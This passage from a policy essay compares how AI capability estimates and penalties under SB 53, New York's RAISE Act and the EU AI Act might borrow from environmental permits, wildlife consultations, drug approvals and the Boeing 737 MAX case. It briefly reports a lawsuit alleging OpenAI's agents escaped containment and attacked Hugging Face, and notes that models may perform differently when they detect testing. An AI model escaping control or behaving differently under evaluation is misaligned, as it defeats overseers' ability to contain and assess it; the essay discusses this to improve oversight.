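The 20% is a guess at the chance that someone discovers the estimate was too low and the authority then proves enough fault. It would be correct if, for example, outsiders discovered half of all serious underestimates and the authority could prove fault in 40% of those. A developer can make fault harder to prove by keeping poor records or by telling its testers to raise doubts only in conversation.

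California has limited means of raising either chance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a policy group's critique, points out that the Act has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. Legislators had removed a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The state therefore depends heavily on employees to report violations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the Act's protection of employees who report false statements about a developer's framework as a major success. The tester in the invented case would probably qualify, because assessing risk was her job. She wouldn't qualify if she were a contractor, because legislators removed contractors from the bill.

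Better detection can't make up for such a low maximum. Doubling the chance of detection to 40% would raise the expected penalty by $200,000 for the Californian developer and €180 million for the EU developer. California would deter underreporting much more by tying the maximum to revenue. Large developers take in more than $500 million a year, so the $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of their revenue.

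### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit is the closest case so far to a penalty for underreporting, although it doesn't concern a low capability estimate. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

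The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The state claims that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and misled people about how well it was containing them, which is almost the opposite of claiming that OpenAI underestimated them.

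OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI developer had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and would keep working with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

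The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI has told investigators. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his office says the company hasn't answered "detailed questions" about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but supplied little beyond public information and redacted messages. The Commission could fine a provider just for giving such an incomplete answer to a formal request, if it could show that the provider did so intentionally or negligently.

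The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53's maximum is $1 million, 400 times as much, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 10,000 misled customers separately, for example, the penalty could reach $25 million.

Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. SB 53's penalty section provides only for a civil penalty, which may be one reason the state used older laws. SB 53 leaves those laws in place, so a state could try the same approach against a developer that published a misleading capability estimate.

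Giving up profits sounds like a complete remedy, but it deters less than one might expect. A developer that pays a penalty *F* and also loses its gain *G* whenever the state catches it will hold back only if

*d* × (*F* + *G*) > *G*.

If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the additional penalty *F* has to be more than four times the gain *G*. Without that penalty, the developer would keep its gain in four cases out of five and break even in the fifth. In the invented case, the gain was about €115 million, so *F* would have to exceed €460 million.

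American authorities have punished companies in other industries, including Boeing and DuPont, for withholding information from regulators. By December 2026, no authority appears to have penalised an AI developer for understating a model's capabilities. New York's penalties had not begun, and the European Commission had been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August. The lack of penalties is weak evidence that developers' estimates have been honest, because there had been little time to catch a dishonest one.

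### When a lower penalty helps

A developer is often the first to learn that its published estimate was too low. In the invented case, the developer might repeat the test with a debugger a month after release and get 62, while nobody outside the company knows. The law would then give it a strong reason to hide the danger, because it faces a fine of up to €900 million if it tells the Commission but an expected fine of only €180 million if it stays quiet.

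In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed solving this problem by giving offenders who report themselves a slightly lower penalty than they could expect if they stayed silent. Offenders then prefer to come forward, and deterrence hardly weakens because breaking the law still costs them almost as much. The authority also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate people who have already confessed.

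In the invented case, the developer should report itself if the reduced fine is a little under €180 million and reporting has no other cost. In practice, it would also have to add a safeguard and might lose customers. If those costs came to €60 million, the fine would have to be below €120 million. The fine and other costs would still total close to €180 million, so the developer would have no more reason than before to publish a weak test.

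The benefit of self-reporting is probably greater for AI models than for offences whose harm is already complete. If a developer reports the score of 62 while the model is in use, the authority can check that the developer adds the missing safeguard before someone exploits the ability. Without such reports, the authority would catch only one case in five on these figures, and perhaps months later.

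Forgiving the whole fine would be too lenient, because a developer could then release a model early based on a weak test, earn two weeks of extra sales, report itself, and pay only for the safeguard it should have added anyway.

California can't achieve much by discounting its penalty for developers who come forward, because the expected penalty for staying silent is only $200,000. Even forgiving all of it wouldn't persuade a company to accept €60 million in other costs.

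A developer should get credit only if it comes forward before outsiders publish a higher score, because after that the authority would learn little from a confession. Better outside testing would let authorities set a higher reduced fine. If the chance of detection rose from 20% to 50%, the expected fine for silence would be €450 million, and a developer with €60 million in other costs from coming forward would accept a reduced fine of almost €390 million.

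A developer should pay no penalty for an honest error, whether or not it reports the error. But its lawyers may fear that a correction will look like an admission of fault. A regulator could reassure them by stating that it won't treat a prompt correction as evidence of carelessness, though it could still use the test records as evidence.

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act expressly gives developers credit for self-reporting. An attorney general could still decide not to sue, or seek a smaller penalty, but a developer can't count on that. SB 53 lets developers amend their incident reports when they learn more, but it has no similar procedure for correcting a capability estimate in a transparency report. In the EU, a quick correction could lower a fine by shortening the infringement.

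New York can charge a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to correct false information in its disclosure statement. This encourages prompt correction, but the statement lists names, addresses and owners, not capability estimates. A daily penalty for leaving a known error in a capability estimate would be more useful, though it would need to be far higher.

### Whether liability rewards silence

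A developer that says nothing can't break a rule against misleading statements. Its lawyers may therefore tell executives to stop discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, where no law requires them to mention it. The state laws add to the pressure to stay silent because they cover exaggeration as well as understatement, so a warning that proves overblown carries some legal risk.

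The rule is more likely to discourage confident claims, including claims that a model is harmless, than to deprive the public of warnings such as OpenAI's in August 2026 that Astra might be at the Critical level. Such a warning carries fairly little legal risk because it openly admits the uncertainty.

When a large developer releases a model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The maximum penalty for failing to publish a compliant report is $1 million, the same as for a misleading statement. New York requires the same summaries.

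Requiring reports to cover certain content works well against developers reporting nothing, but less well against vague reports. The Assembly committee's analysis acknowledges that SB 53 doesn't set particular standards for the disclosures. A developer might comply by writing that it assessed the risk of cyberattacks and found it acceptable. The developer also only has to summarise the assessments it carried out, and the law doesn't require it to run a demanding test.

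A vague report can be misleading if it leaves readers with a false belief. The developer in the invented case could have protected itself by adding one sentence saying that the model had no debugger and that a debugger nearly doubled the previous model's score. Giving honest detail is often a better defence than saying less, although a company worried about its launch date may not want readers to see it.

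Lawmakers could make reports less vague by requiring specific facts about each test, such as which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, how much computing power the testers used, how often the model refused, and whether any tester had objected to the result in writing. The developer in the invented example would then have had to disclose the missing debugger or lie about it. An investigator could check either answer against the test logs, which is much easier than proving that an accurate score was misleading.

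New York may be able to do this without another statute, because the amended RAISE Act lets the office that administers it adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power, so the state's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

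## When forecasts in environmental permits prove too low

For decades, American environmental law has relied on companies' forecasts of their own pollution. A company that wants to rebuild part of a power station estimates how much more the station will pollute afterwards. If the estimate is low, the company can avoid installing expensive equipment, much as an AI developer can avoid adding a safeguard if its capability estimate is low. The law has several ways of dealing with a forecast that proves wrong, and AI rules have copied only parts of them.

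### Forecasting a plant's emissions

New Source Review, a programme under the Clean Air Act, requires a permit to build a large new source of air pollution. Plants that existed when Congress created the programme in 1977 are exempt until their owners modify them in a way that significantly increases emissions. For sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, an increase of 40 tons a year or more counts as significant. An owner who expects an increase that large must get a permit and install modern pollution controls.

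The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to compare a plant's current emissions with the most it could emit after a change to the plant. A federal appeals court rejected this test for power stations in 1990 because it assumed they would run continuously. The EPA then let utilities forecast their actual emissions, and made them track those emissions for five years so that they couldn't benefit from deliberately low forecasts. *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (Rogers, 2013) describes this history and the current version of the test, which also covers other industries.

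The operator takes its forecast and subtracts the plant's current emissions. It also subtracts "demand growth", meaning any increase that the old plant could have produced anyway and that has nothing to do with the project. The remainder determines what the operator must do. Here are four invented plants that each emit 1,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year before the work:

| Forecast after the work | Share put down to demand growth | Increase that counts | Operator's duty |
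|---|---|---|---|
| 1,070 tons | 10 tons | 60 tons | Get a permit and install controls |
| 1,060 tons | 30 tons | 30 tons | Report the forecast, monitor emissions for at least five years, and report if they exceed it |
| 1,060 tons | 50 tons | 10 tons | Keep a record of the calculation |
| 1,015 tons | None | 15 tons | None |

The monitoring duty starts at 20 tons, which is half the threshold. The record-keeping duty applies to operators that get below 20 tons only by subtracting demand growth. Monitoring lasts ten years instead of five if the project raises the plant's capacity.

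If emissions later rise significantly because of the project, the operator faces fines and needs the permit after all. Adding controls to a finished plant almost always costs more than including them in the original work, so operators have a reason to forecast cautiously.

### DTE Energy and the right to challenge a forecast

In March 2010 DTE Energy, a Michigan utility, began a $65 million overhaul of one unit at its coal-fired power station in Monroe. The day before work started, it sent state regulators a forecast that the unit's sulphur dioxide emissions would rise by 3,701 tons a year and its nitrogen oxides by 4,096 tons. Each increase was roughly 100 times the threshold for requiring a permit. DTE attributed both increases entirely to growing demand for electricity, counted no increase from the overhaul itself, and went ahead without a permit.

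The EPA sued that August. The trial court ruled that the agency could not sue until measurements showed an increase.

In 2013 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, reversed that decision by two votes to one. Rogers wrote for the majority that operators don't need the EPA's approval before they start building, but they must follow the rules for making a forecast. The EPA can sue at once if they don't, for example if they choose the wrong baseline years or mistake the 40-ton threshold for 400. Otherwise regulators would have no sound forecast to compare with later measurements. But if the EPA could second-guess every judgement in a forecast, a system of forecasting and reporting would turn into one of prior approval.

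The dissenting judge, Alice Batchelder, thought this had already happened. She argued that if the EPA can ask a court to stop construction because it disagrees with a forecast, the only difference from prior approval is which side has to sue.

The trial court then ruled for DTE again, reasoning that the EPA could give the forecast only a cursory check. The Sixth Circuit reversed it a second time. Daughtrey (2017), in *United States v. DTE Energy*, found that DTE had supported its subtraction with no facts, only its "business and engineering judgment". The unit had already been running whenever it could, but breakdowns kept it idle almost 20% of the time. The overhaul was meant to let it run for at least 12 more days a year, so the extra emissions were related to the work. When the EPA reran DTE's computer model, the results pointed to falling demand.

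Emissions from the unit never rose. They were lower in 2011 and 2012 than before the overhaul, partly because DTE managed the unit to keep them down. All three judges still accepted that, after the 2013 ruling, later measurements could not excuse a forecast that broke the rules.

The judges did not agree on how closely the EPA may examine a forecast. Batchelder voted with Daughtrey only because she considered herself bound by the 2013 decision, and the judge who had written that decision dissented because he thought DTE had met its basic requirements. Jaffe (2017), in *The NSR Regulations Still Make No Sense*, complained that Daughtrey's reasoning was really one judge's minority opinion. He is right that it is a weak precedent for detailed review, but the 2013 majority supported the narrower point that the EPA can challenge an improper forecast before emissions rise.

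The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2017, according to E&E News. DTE settled in 2020, agreeing to install pollution controls or convert to natural gas, pay a $1.8 million penalty and spend $5.5 million to replace old buses, the EPA announced.

The distinction between a badly made forecast and one that turns out wrong also matters for AI, because a developer that tests carelessly should be held responsible even if nobody misuses its model.

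DTE's subtraction also likely has an equivalent in AI. A developer whose model does much better than expected could attribute the whole difference to outsiders' new tools, just as DTE attributed its whole increase to demand. New Source Review requires the operator to document how much it excluded and why. A similar rule for AI would require the developer to show that competent testers could not have built comparable tools.

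### Waiting for emissions to rise

The EPA is allowed to challenge forecasts early but currently chooses not to. In December 2017 its administrator, Scott Pruitt, announced that the agency would no longer second-guess them. Regan (2022), in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, withdrew that policy in full. Zeldin (2025), in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test*, restored it on 15 September 2025, arguing that Regan had given no reasons for the withdrawal and had left companies without guidance. According to Morgan Lewis' *EPA Plans to Restore Policy Preventing ‘Second Guessing’ of Emissions Estimates* (2025), the occasion for restoring the policy was a White House meeting on AI, and the aim was to help companies build data centres.

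Under the policy, the EPA waits for data from the five or ten years after a project before deciding whether to enforce, as Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *New Source Review* explains. Environmental groups can still sue on their own.

The case for waiting is that operators know their plants best and pay heavily if they are wrong. This argument is reasonable when the regulator will eventually get good measurements and the harm builds up slowly. But people near the plant may breathe the extra pollution for years before the EPA acts. The policy is also easy to reverse, as two changes of administration have shown.

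A second Michigan case shows what can happen after emissions are measured. EES Coke, a DTE subsidiary, runs ovens on Zug Island, near Detroit, that turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. Its permit limited how much of the ovens' own gas it could burn to heat them. In 2014 the company asked the state to remove the limit permanently, forecasting no significant increase in emissions, and the state granted the new permit.

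Two years later U.S. Steel began taking less of the gas, and EES Coke burned more of it in the ovens instead. In 2018 the plant emitted more than 3,200 tons of sulphur dioxide, against a baseline of under 2,100, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Orders EES Coke Battery to Comply with Clean Air Act*. The increase was more than 27 times the threshold.

EES Coke argued that it had a valid permit and that outside events had caused the increase. *Court Adheres to Broad Meaning of “Operator” in NSR Enforcement* (jmaiden, 2025) reports that the court rejected both defences in August 2025. The plant could not have burned the gas this way under the old limit, so EES Coke couldn't subtract the increase as demand growth. The state's approval did not protect it either. The government did not have to prove bad faith, because the Clean Air Act imposes strict liability.

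In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ordered EES Coke and three DTE companies to pay $100,000,001, apply for the missing permits and put $20 million into local air-quality projects. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, $100 million of the penalty was for the unpermitted change, which leaves $1 for the other violation, the failure to report from 2018 onward that emissions had exceeded the forecast.

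The court found that the companies had saved about $70 million by not complying. If they had weighed only that saving against a $100 million penalty, compliance would have seemed cheaper only if they expected more than a 70% chance of paying. Even this penalty would therefore not deter a company that thought it would probably escape notice. The penalty for concealing the wrong forecast was only symbolic.

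The companies have appealed. DTE's lawyers say the judge "crossed a line" by awarding relief to people who never sued (Blitchok and Tavares, 2026, *DTE Energy attacks $100 million fine for Zug Island pollution on appeal*). The Justice Department has asked the Sixth Circuit to uphold the penalty (Lotshaw, 2026, *Feds Urge 6th Circ. To Affirm $100M DTE Clean Air Act Penalty*). So the administration that won't challenge forecasts in advance is defending a large penalty for one that proved wrong. By November the state was reviewing EES Coke's application for a new permit (Tavares, 2026, *State reviews Zug Island coke plant's air quality permit application*).

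The closest AI rule is the EU Code of Practice's duty to monitor a model after release and update its Model Report. But the Code doesn't require anyone to compare later results with a fixed number. California and New York have no equivalent.

The European Commission is in a stronger position to challenge an estimate early than the EPA was in 2010, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets it test a model without waiting for an incident. California is in a weaker position than the EPA, which could accuse DTE of breaking detailed rules on how to make a forecast, because SB 53 leaves the method to each developer's own framework.

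### Caps that keep a plant out of strict review

A company planning a new plant can avoid New Source Review's strictest requirements by promising to run the plant less than it could. The law classifies a new plant by its potential emissions, which normally means its emissions if it ran at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year. An enforceable limit lowers its potential emissions. Regulators call a plant that stays below the threshold only because of such a limit a "synthetic minor" source.

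Suppose a company wants to build a plant that emits 100 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour, in a category where the threshold for a major source is 250 tons a year. Its potential emissions are

100 × 8,760 / 2,000 = 438 tons,

so it would need a full review and the best available controls. The company instead accepts a cap of 4,800 hours a year. That brings the figure down to 240 tons, and the company builds the plant without the controls.

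Three years later business is good, and the company asks to run the plant for 5,400 hours, which would raise emissions by 30 tons, to 270. Under the relaxation rule, 40 CFR 52.21(r)(4), if a source becomes major solely because someone relaxed an enforceable limit, the review requirements apply to the whole plant "as though construction had not yet commenced". The company must therefore justify and control all 270 tons, including the 240 it was already allowed to emit, even though an existing major plant could add 30 tons without reaching the 40-ton threshold. If the best available controls remove 90% of the pollution, the plant would emit 27 tons.

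Without this rule, a company could build any plant under a tight cap and then loosen the cap a little at a time. The rule takes away the advantage of having built first. It doesn't punish the company for having accepted the cap, and it applies whether or not the company always planned to escape it.

A cap counts only if it is practically enforceable, meaning an inspector can tell whether the plant is complying. A permit that only set a limit of 240 tons a year would be a poor cap if nobody measured the plant's emissions. In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific* (1987), a federal court in Colorado refused to count blanket limits on emissions for this reason, but held that limits on hours or production could count. EPA guidance from 1989 took the same approach. A practically enforceable cap on the invented plant would limit its hours, require a meter that logs them, and make the company report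 the total every month.

Regulators apply the cap of 4,800 hours to every period of twelve consecutive months, because a cap on each calendar year would let the plant run without stopping from July to the following June. It would run for 4,416 hours in the first year and 4,344 in the second, within the cap both times, and still emit 438 tons in twelve months.

Even a well-written cap must be enforced. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a group of public employees alleged that Colorado's air programme failed to make synthetic minor sources comply with the state's rules, and their allegation led to an EPA report in 2022.

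No AI rule fully serves the same purpose. A developer might release a model without its strongest safeguards because customers can't use the model to run code, then switch on code execution six months later. A relaxation rule would require the developer to justify the model with code execution as if it had never been released, and to add whatever safeguards a new model of that kind would need.

The EU Code's full assessment of changed models comes close, but the developer can reuse parts of the previous assessment. The laws in California and New York may not cover a newly enabled tool.

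AI law could borrow this mechanism fairly easily, at least for models that developers run on their own servers. The developer's logs would record whether customers were running code, just as the meter records the plant's hours. The cap would need to be written as carefully as any other control commitment. No cap is practically enforceable for models whose weights have been published.

### Reopening a wildlife consultation

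Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must consult wildlife officials before it carries out, funds or permits a project that may affect a protected species. The officials forecast the project's effects in a "biological opinion". If they allow the project to proceed, they normally specify how much "incidental take" they expect, meaning how many animals the project will kill, injure or otherwise harm as a side effect. A project that stays within this limit and meets the officials' conditions is exempt from the Act's general ban on harming the species.

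Under 50 CFR 402.16, the agency must reopen the consultation if the project exceeds the permitted take. It must also do so if new information reveals effects that officials hadn't considered, if a change to the project causes such effects, or if the government protects another species or habitat that the project may affect.

If a dam's biological opinion allows it to kill 20 sturgeon a year and it kills a 21st, the agency must reopen the consultation, whether or not anyone made a mistake. The agency must also reopen it if the dam has killed only three sturgeon but a new study shows that the dam warms the river and destroys eggs downstream.

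Reopening a consultation doesn't automatically stop the project, but until the consultation ends, section 7(d) of the Act forbids irreversible commitments of resources that would rule out a less harmful alternative. A similar rule for AI would let a developer keep a hosted model running during a retest, perhaps with restrictions, but would forbid publishing the weights until the retest was finished.

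The duty to reopen consultation applies only while the federal agency keeps some discretionary involvement in the project or control over it. If the agency has issued a final permit and can no longer change it, the rule doesn't require a new consultation, which would achieve little. A developer that has published a model's weights similarly has little power to change the release.

The EU Code's rule on updating Model Reports is the closest AI equivalent and matches the wildlife rule well, since both cover new evidence as well as changes and measured harm. But wildlife officials set the permitted take, while a signatory of the Code writes its own conditions. A project that exceeds its permitted take also risks losing its legal protection straight away, whereas a signatory may keep its model on the market while it updates the report. The state AI laws have no such rule for unmodified models.

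### Volkswagen's diesel cars

An operator that forecasts too little pollution at least lets regulators measure the result. Volkswagen built cars that interfered with the measurement.

American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It switched the emission controls fully on during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation.

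Researchers exposed this while studying how clean diesel cars were in ordinary driving; they were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drive them on American roads. In results released in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW stayed mostly at or below it. The BMW's performance showed that road driving alone did not explain the excess.

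The measurements didn't show why the Volkswagens polluted so much. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found they still emitted far too much. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results.

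Outside testers found the discrepancy, but only a regulator that could withhold approval got an explanation. Most AI authorities don't grant approvals, so they can't apply the same pressure.

Volkswagen had sold about 11 million affected cars worldwide, and Germany's regulator ordered a recall of 2.4 million of them. In the United States, a 2016 settlement of up to $14.7 billion set aside as much as $10 billion to buy back or repair about 475,000 cars and compensate their owners, or roughly $21,000 a car. Owners could sell their cars back at their value before the scandal or, if regulators approved a repair, keep them and have them repaired. Volkswagen had to remove or fix at least 85% of the cars by June 2019 or pay more.

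In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The Clean Air Act treats each car with software that cheats emissions tests as a separate violation, so the possible fines grew with the number of cars sold. SB 53 doesn't give courts a comparable way to count violations.

For AI, the closest equivalent of a road test is to compare a model's performance in testing with its performance in ordinary use, with a second model as the control, as the BMW was. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, but a model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone intending it. A gap between its performance in testing and in use would therefore be a reason to investigate rather than proof of fraud.

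### Tons and test scores

Sulphur dioxide emissions from different furnaces can be added together because a ton from one is the same quantity as a ton from another. If three furnaces each add 15 tons, the plant has added 45 and crossed the 40-ton threshold. AI capability has no agreed unit, so if a model gains 15 points on each of three tests, in hacking, biology and persuasion, adding them up to 45 doesn't give a meaningful total. Even on a single test, solving ten more easy tasks isn't the same gain as solving ten more hard ones.

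This makes each mechanism harder to transfer. New Source Review can use one threshold for every plant, while AI developers describe their thresholds in words and choose different tests. A cap on a synthetic minor source works because engineers can calculate what the plant would emit if it ran all year. Nobody can calculate a model's maximum ability from its design, so nobody knows how far a restriction keeps the model below that maximum.

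Monitoring also works differently for AI models. Instruments in a chimney record the pollution whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so they usually expose a bad forecast, but a model's hidden ability goes unrecorded until someone finds a way to bring it out. Copying the five-year monitoring period would achieve little unless the developer also had to keep retesting the model with better methods throughout.

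Because emissions from different sources add up, a polluter can also partly offset its excess by paying for cuts elsewhere. Volkswagen had to put $2.7 billion into projects that reduced nitrogen oxides from other sources, and DTE paid for cleaner buses. Such projects clean the air, though they don't help someone who has already had an asthma attack. If an AI model has already given criminals an attack method, its developer can't offset that by making another model safer.

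A clear trigger is still possible without a unit for measuring harm. Wildlife officials often can't count the animals a project harms, because small fish or insects die unseen. Their rules allow them to use a surrogate, such as the area of damaged habitat, if they explain how it relates to the harm and why counting isn't practical, and specify exactly when the project exceeds the limit. A score on a named hacking test could similarly serve as a surrogate for the damage a model might help attackers do.

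The surrogate has to be a limit that the project could exceed. In *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Allen* (2007), a federal appeals court rejected a limit that covered every spotted owl associated with a planned logging project. The loggers could therefore have carried out the whole plan without triggering a new consultation. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it promised to reassess its model when the score "exceeds expected performance" and then let its expectations rise with each result.

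A test score is a less durable surrogate than an acre of forest, because models may learn the test's answers or come to solve nearly every task. A rule that relies on a named test should therefore specify who will replace the test and when, rather than leave that choice to the developer whose model the test can no longer measure well.

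## When approvals of drugs, aircraft, nuclear plants and chemicals prove mistaken

A power company can often rely on its own emissions forecast to start building. Drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors need a regulator's approval first, which the regulator can withdraw if it learns the evidence was wrong. American chemical law was looser and let companies keep selling substances already in use when Congress passed it in 1976. Each system has had to correct serious underestimates, mostly through duties and powers that applied after approval.

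### Vioxx and the power to order a trial

The US Food and Drug Administration approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck had tested it mainly to show that it relieved pain and was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Those trials gave no clear sign that it caused heart attacks.

A warning came in 2000 from a trial called VIGOR, which gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against four on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. The FDA had no power to impose a new warning and didn't reach agreement with Merck on one until April 2002.

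While testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, Merck found that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems. The trial gave 2,586 patients either Vioxx or a placebo. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had clotting problems, compared with 26 on the placebo. The yearly rates were 1.50 and 0.78 cases per 100 patients, which made the risk 1.92 times as high on Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

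At those rates, a three-month trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have, on average, about four cases on Vioxx and two on the placebo. Chance alone often produces a difference that small. Short trials could show that the drug relieved pain but not that it was safe to take for years, just as a capability test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

In 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million to settle the US government's claims over Vioxx. Of that, $321.6 million was a criminal penalty for promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, not for underestimating its danger. The civil part also covered claims that Merck had misled people about the drug's effects on the heart.

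The U.S. Congress' *H. R. 3580* (2007) gave the FDA more power over drugs it has already approved. Since 25 March 2008, the FDA has been able to require studies and clinical trials after approval, and the company must supply a timetable and report its progress. The Act also lets the FDA require programmes to manage a drug's risks and changes to its safety labelling. Evidence of a serious risk can come from a trial, reports of side effects or published research. A company notified of a labelling problem has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed, and the FDA can then order the change.

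When the FDA approved the arthritis drug tofacitinib in November 2012, it used the new power to make Pfizer run a trial in 4,362 patients aged 50 or over with at least one risk factor for heart disease. Over a median of four years, 4.2% of those on tofacitinib developed cancer, against 2.9% on an older type of treatment. Some 3.4% of those on tofacitinib had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease, against 2.5% on the older treatment. The difference in heart attacks, strokes and deaths could have been chance, but the trial had failed to show that tofacitinib was as safe as the alternative. In 2021 the FDA ordered stronger warnings and limited the drug to patients for whom the older drugs had failed.

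The correction took almost nine years because it depended on waiting for people to fall ill. Most AI models would be out of use long before then, but retesting a model with a debugger takes weeks, so a power to order tests could work much faster for AI than for drugs.

No AI authority has an express power to make a developer run and pay for a particular test. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, and could probably demand better testing under its general power to enforce the AI Act's evaluation duties. The attorneys general of California and New York have no similar power unless the developer has promised the test in its own framework.

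The FDA can also withdraw an approval after offering the company a hearing. One ground is that the drug is "not shown to be safe" when the FDA considers new clinical experience, or tests by new methods, together with the original evidence. The agency doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous or that the company made a mistake. In an emergency, the government can suspend the approval first and hold the hearing afterwards, as it did with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

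By contrast, a developer releases an AI model because it believes the model lacks an ability, and a regulator that disagrees has to show that the model has it.

### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that dates from 1967. Its larger engines could push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air.

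Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 it approved a redesign that let the system also work at low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the largest movement in one activation had grown from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and two activations at the new limit would move the stabiliser about 5 degrees, roughly as far as it could go.

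In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard analyses as the plane's design changed. Boeing had also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without adding safety margins for errors it hadn't foreseen.

Aircraft engineers grade a possible failure by its worst likely effect, and the grade determines how rare the failure has to be. By convention, a "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. Grading a failure one level too low therefore allows it to happen 100 times as often. Boeing gave MCAS a less critical rating that avoided more complex safety assessments, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

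Boeing already had evidence that its assumptions might be wrong. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS malfunction and found the result "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing repeatedly recorded the test result in internal documents but never shared it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because no specific rule required it to.

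Commercial pressure also discouraged openness. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 its employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. A colleague authorised to do certification work for the FAA accepted the plan. Boeing later replied that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, acknowledged it was hard to know whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate or just bad judgement.

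Only some FAA staff knew about the redesign. Boeing filed no certification documents detailing the change, according to the inspector general's report quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but The Columbian reports that the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment didn't know the system had become more powerful.

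On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved the redesign of MCAS. Just over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House committee couldn't establish whether Forkner knew.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS flight-control software until after the first crash.

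The rule for modified aircraft contributed to this. It required Boeing to assess the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected, but the international panel found that the process dealt poorly with cumulative effects and with interactions between systems. An AI developer that assesses each small update against the previous version can make the same mistake.

### The grounding and the 2020 reform

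Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, but the order didn't mention MCAS.

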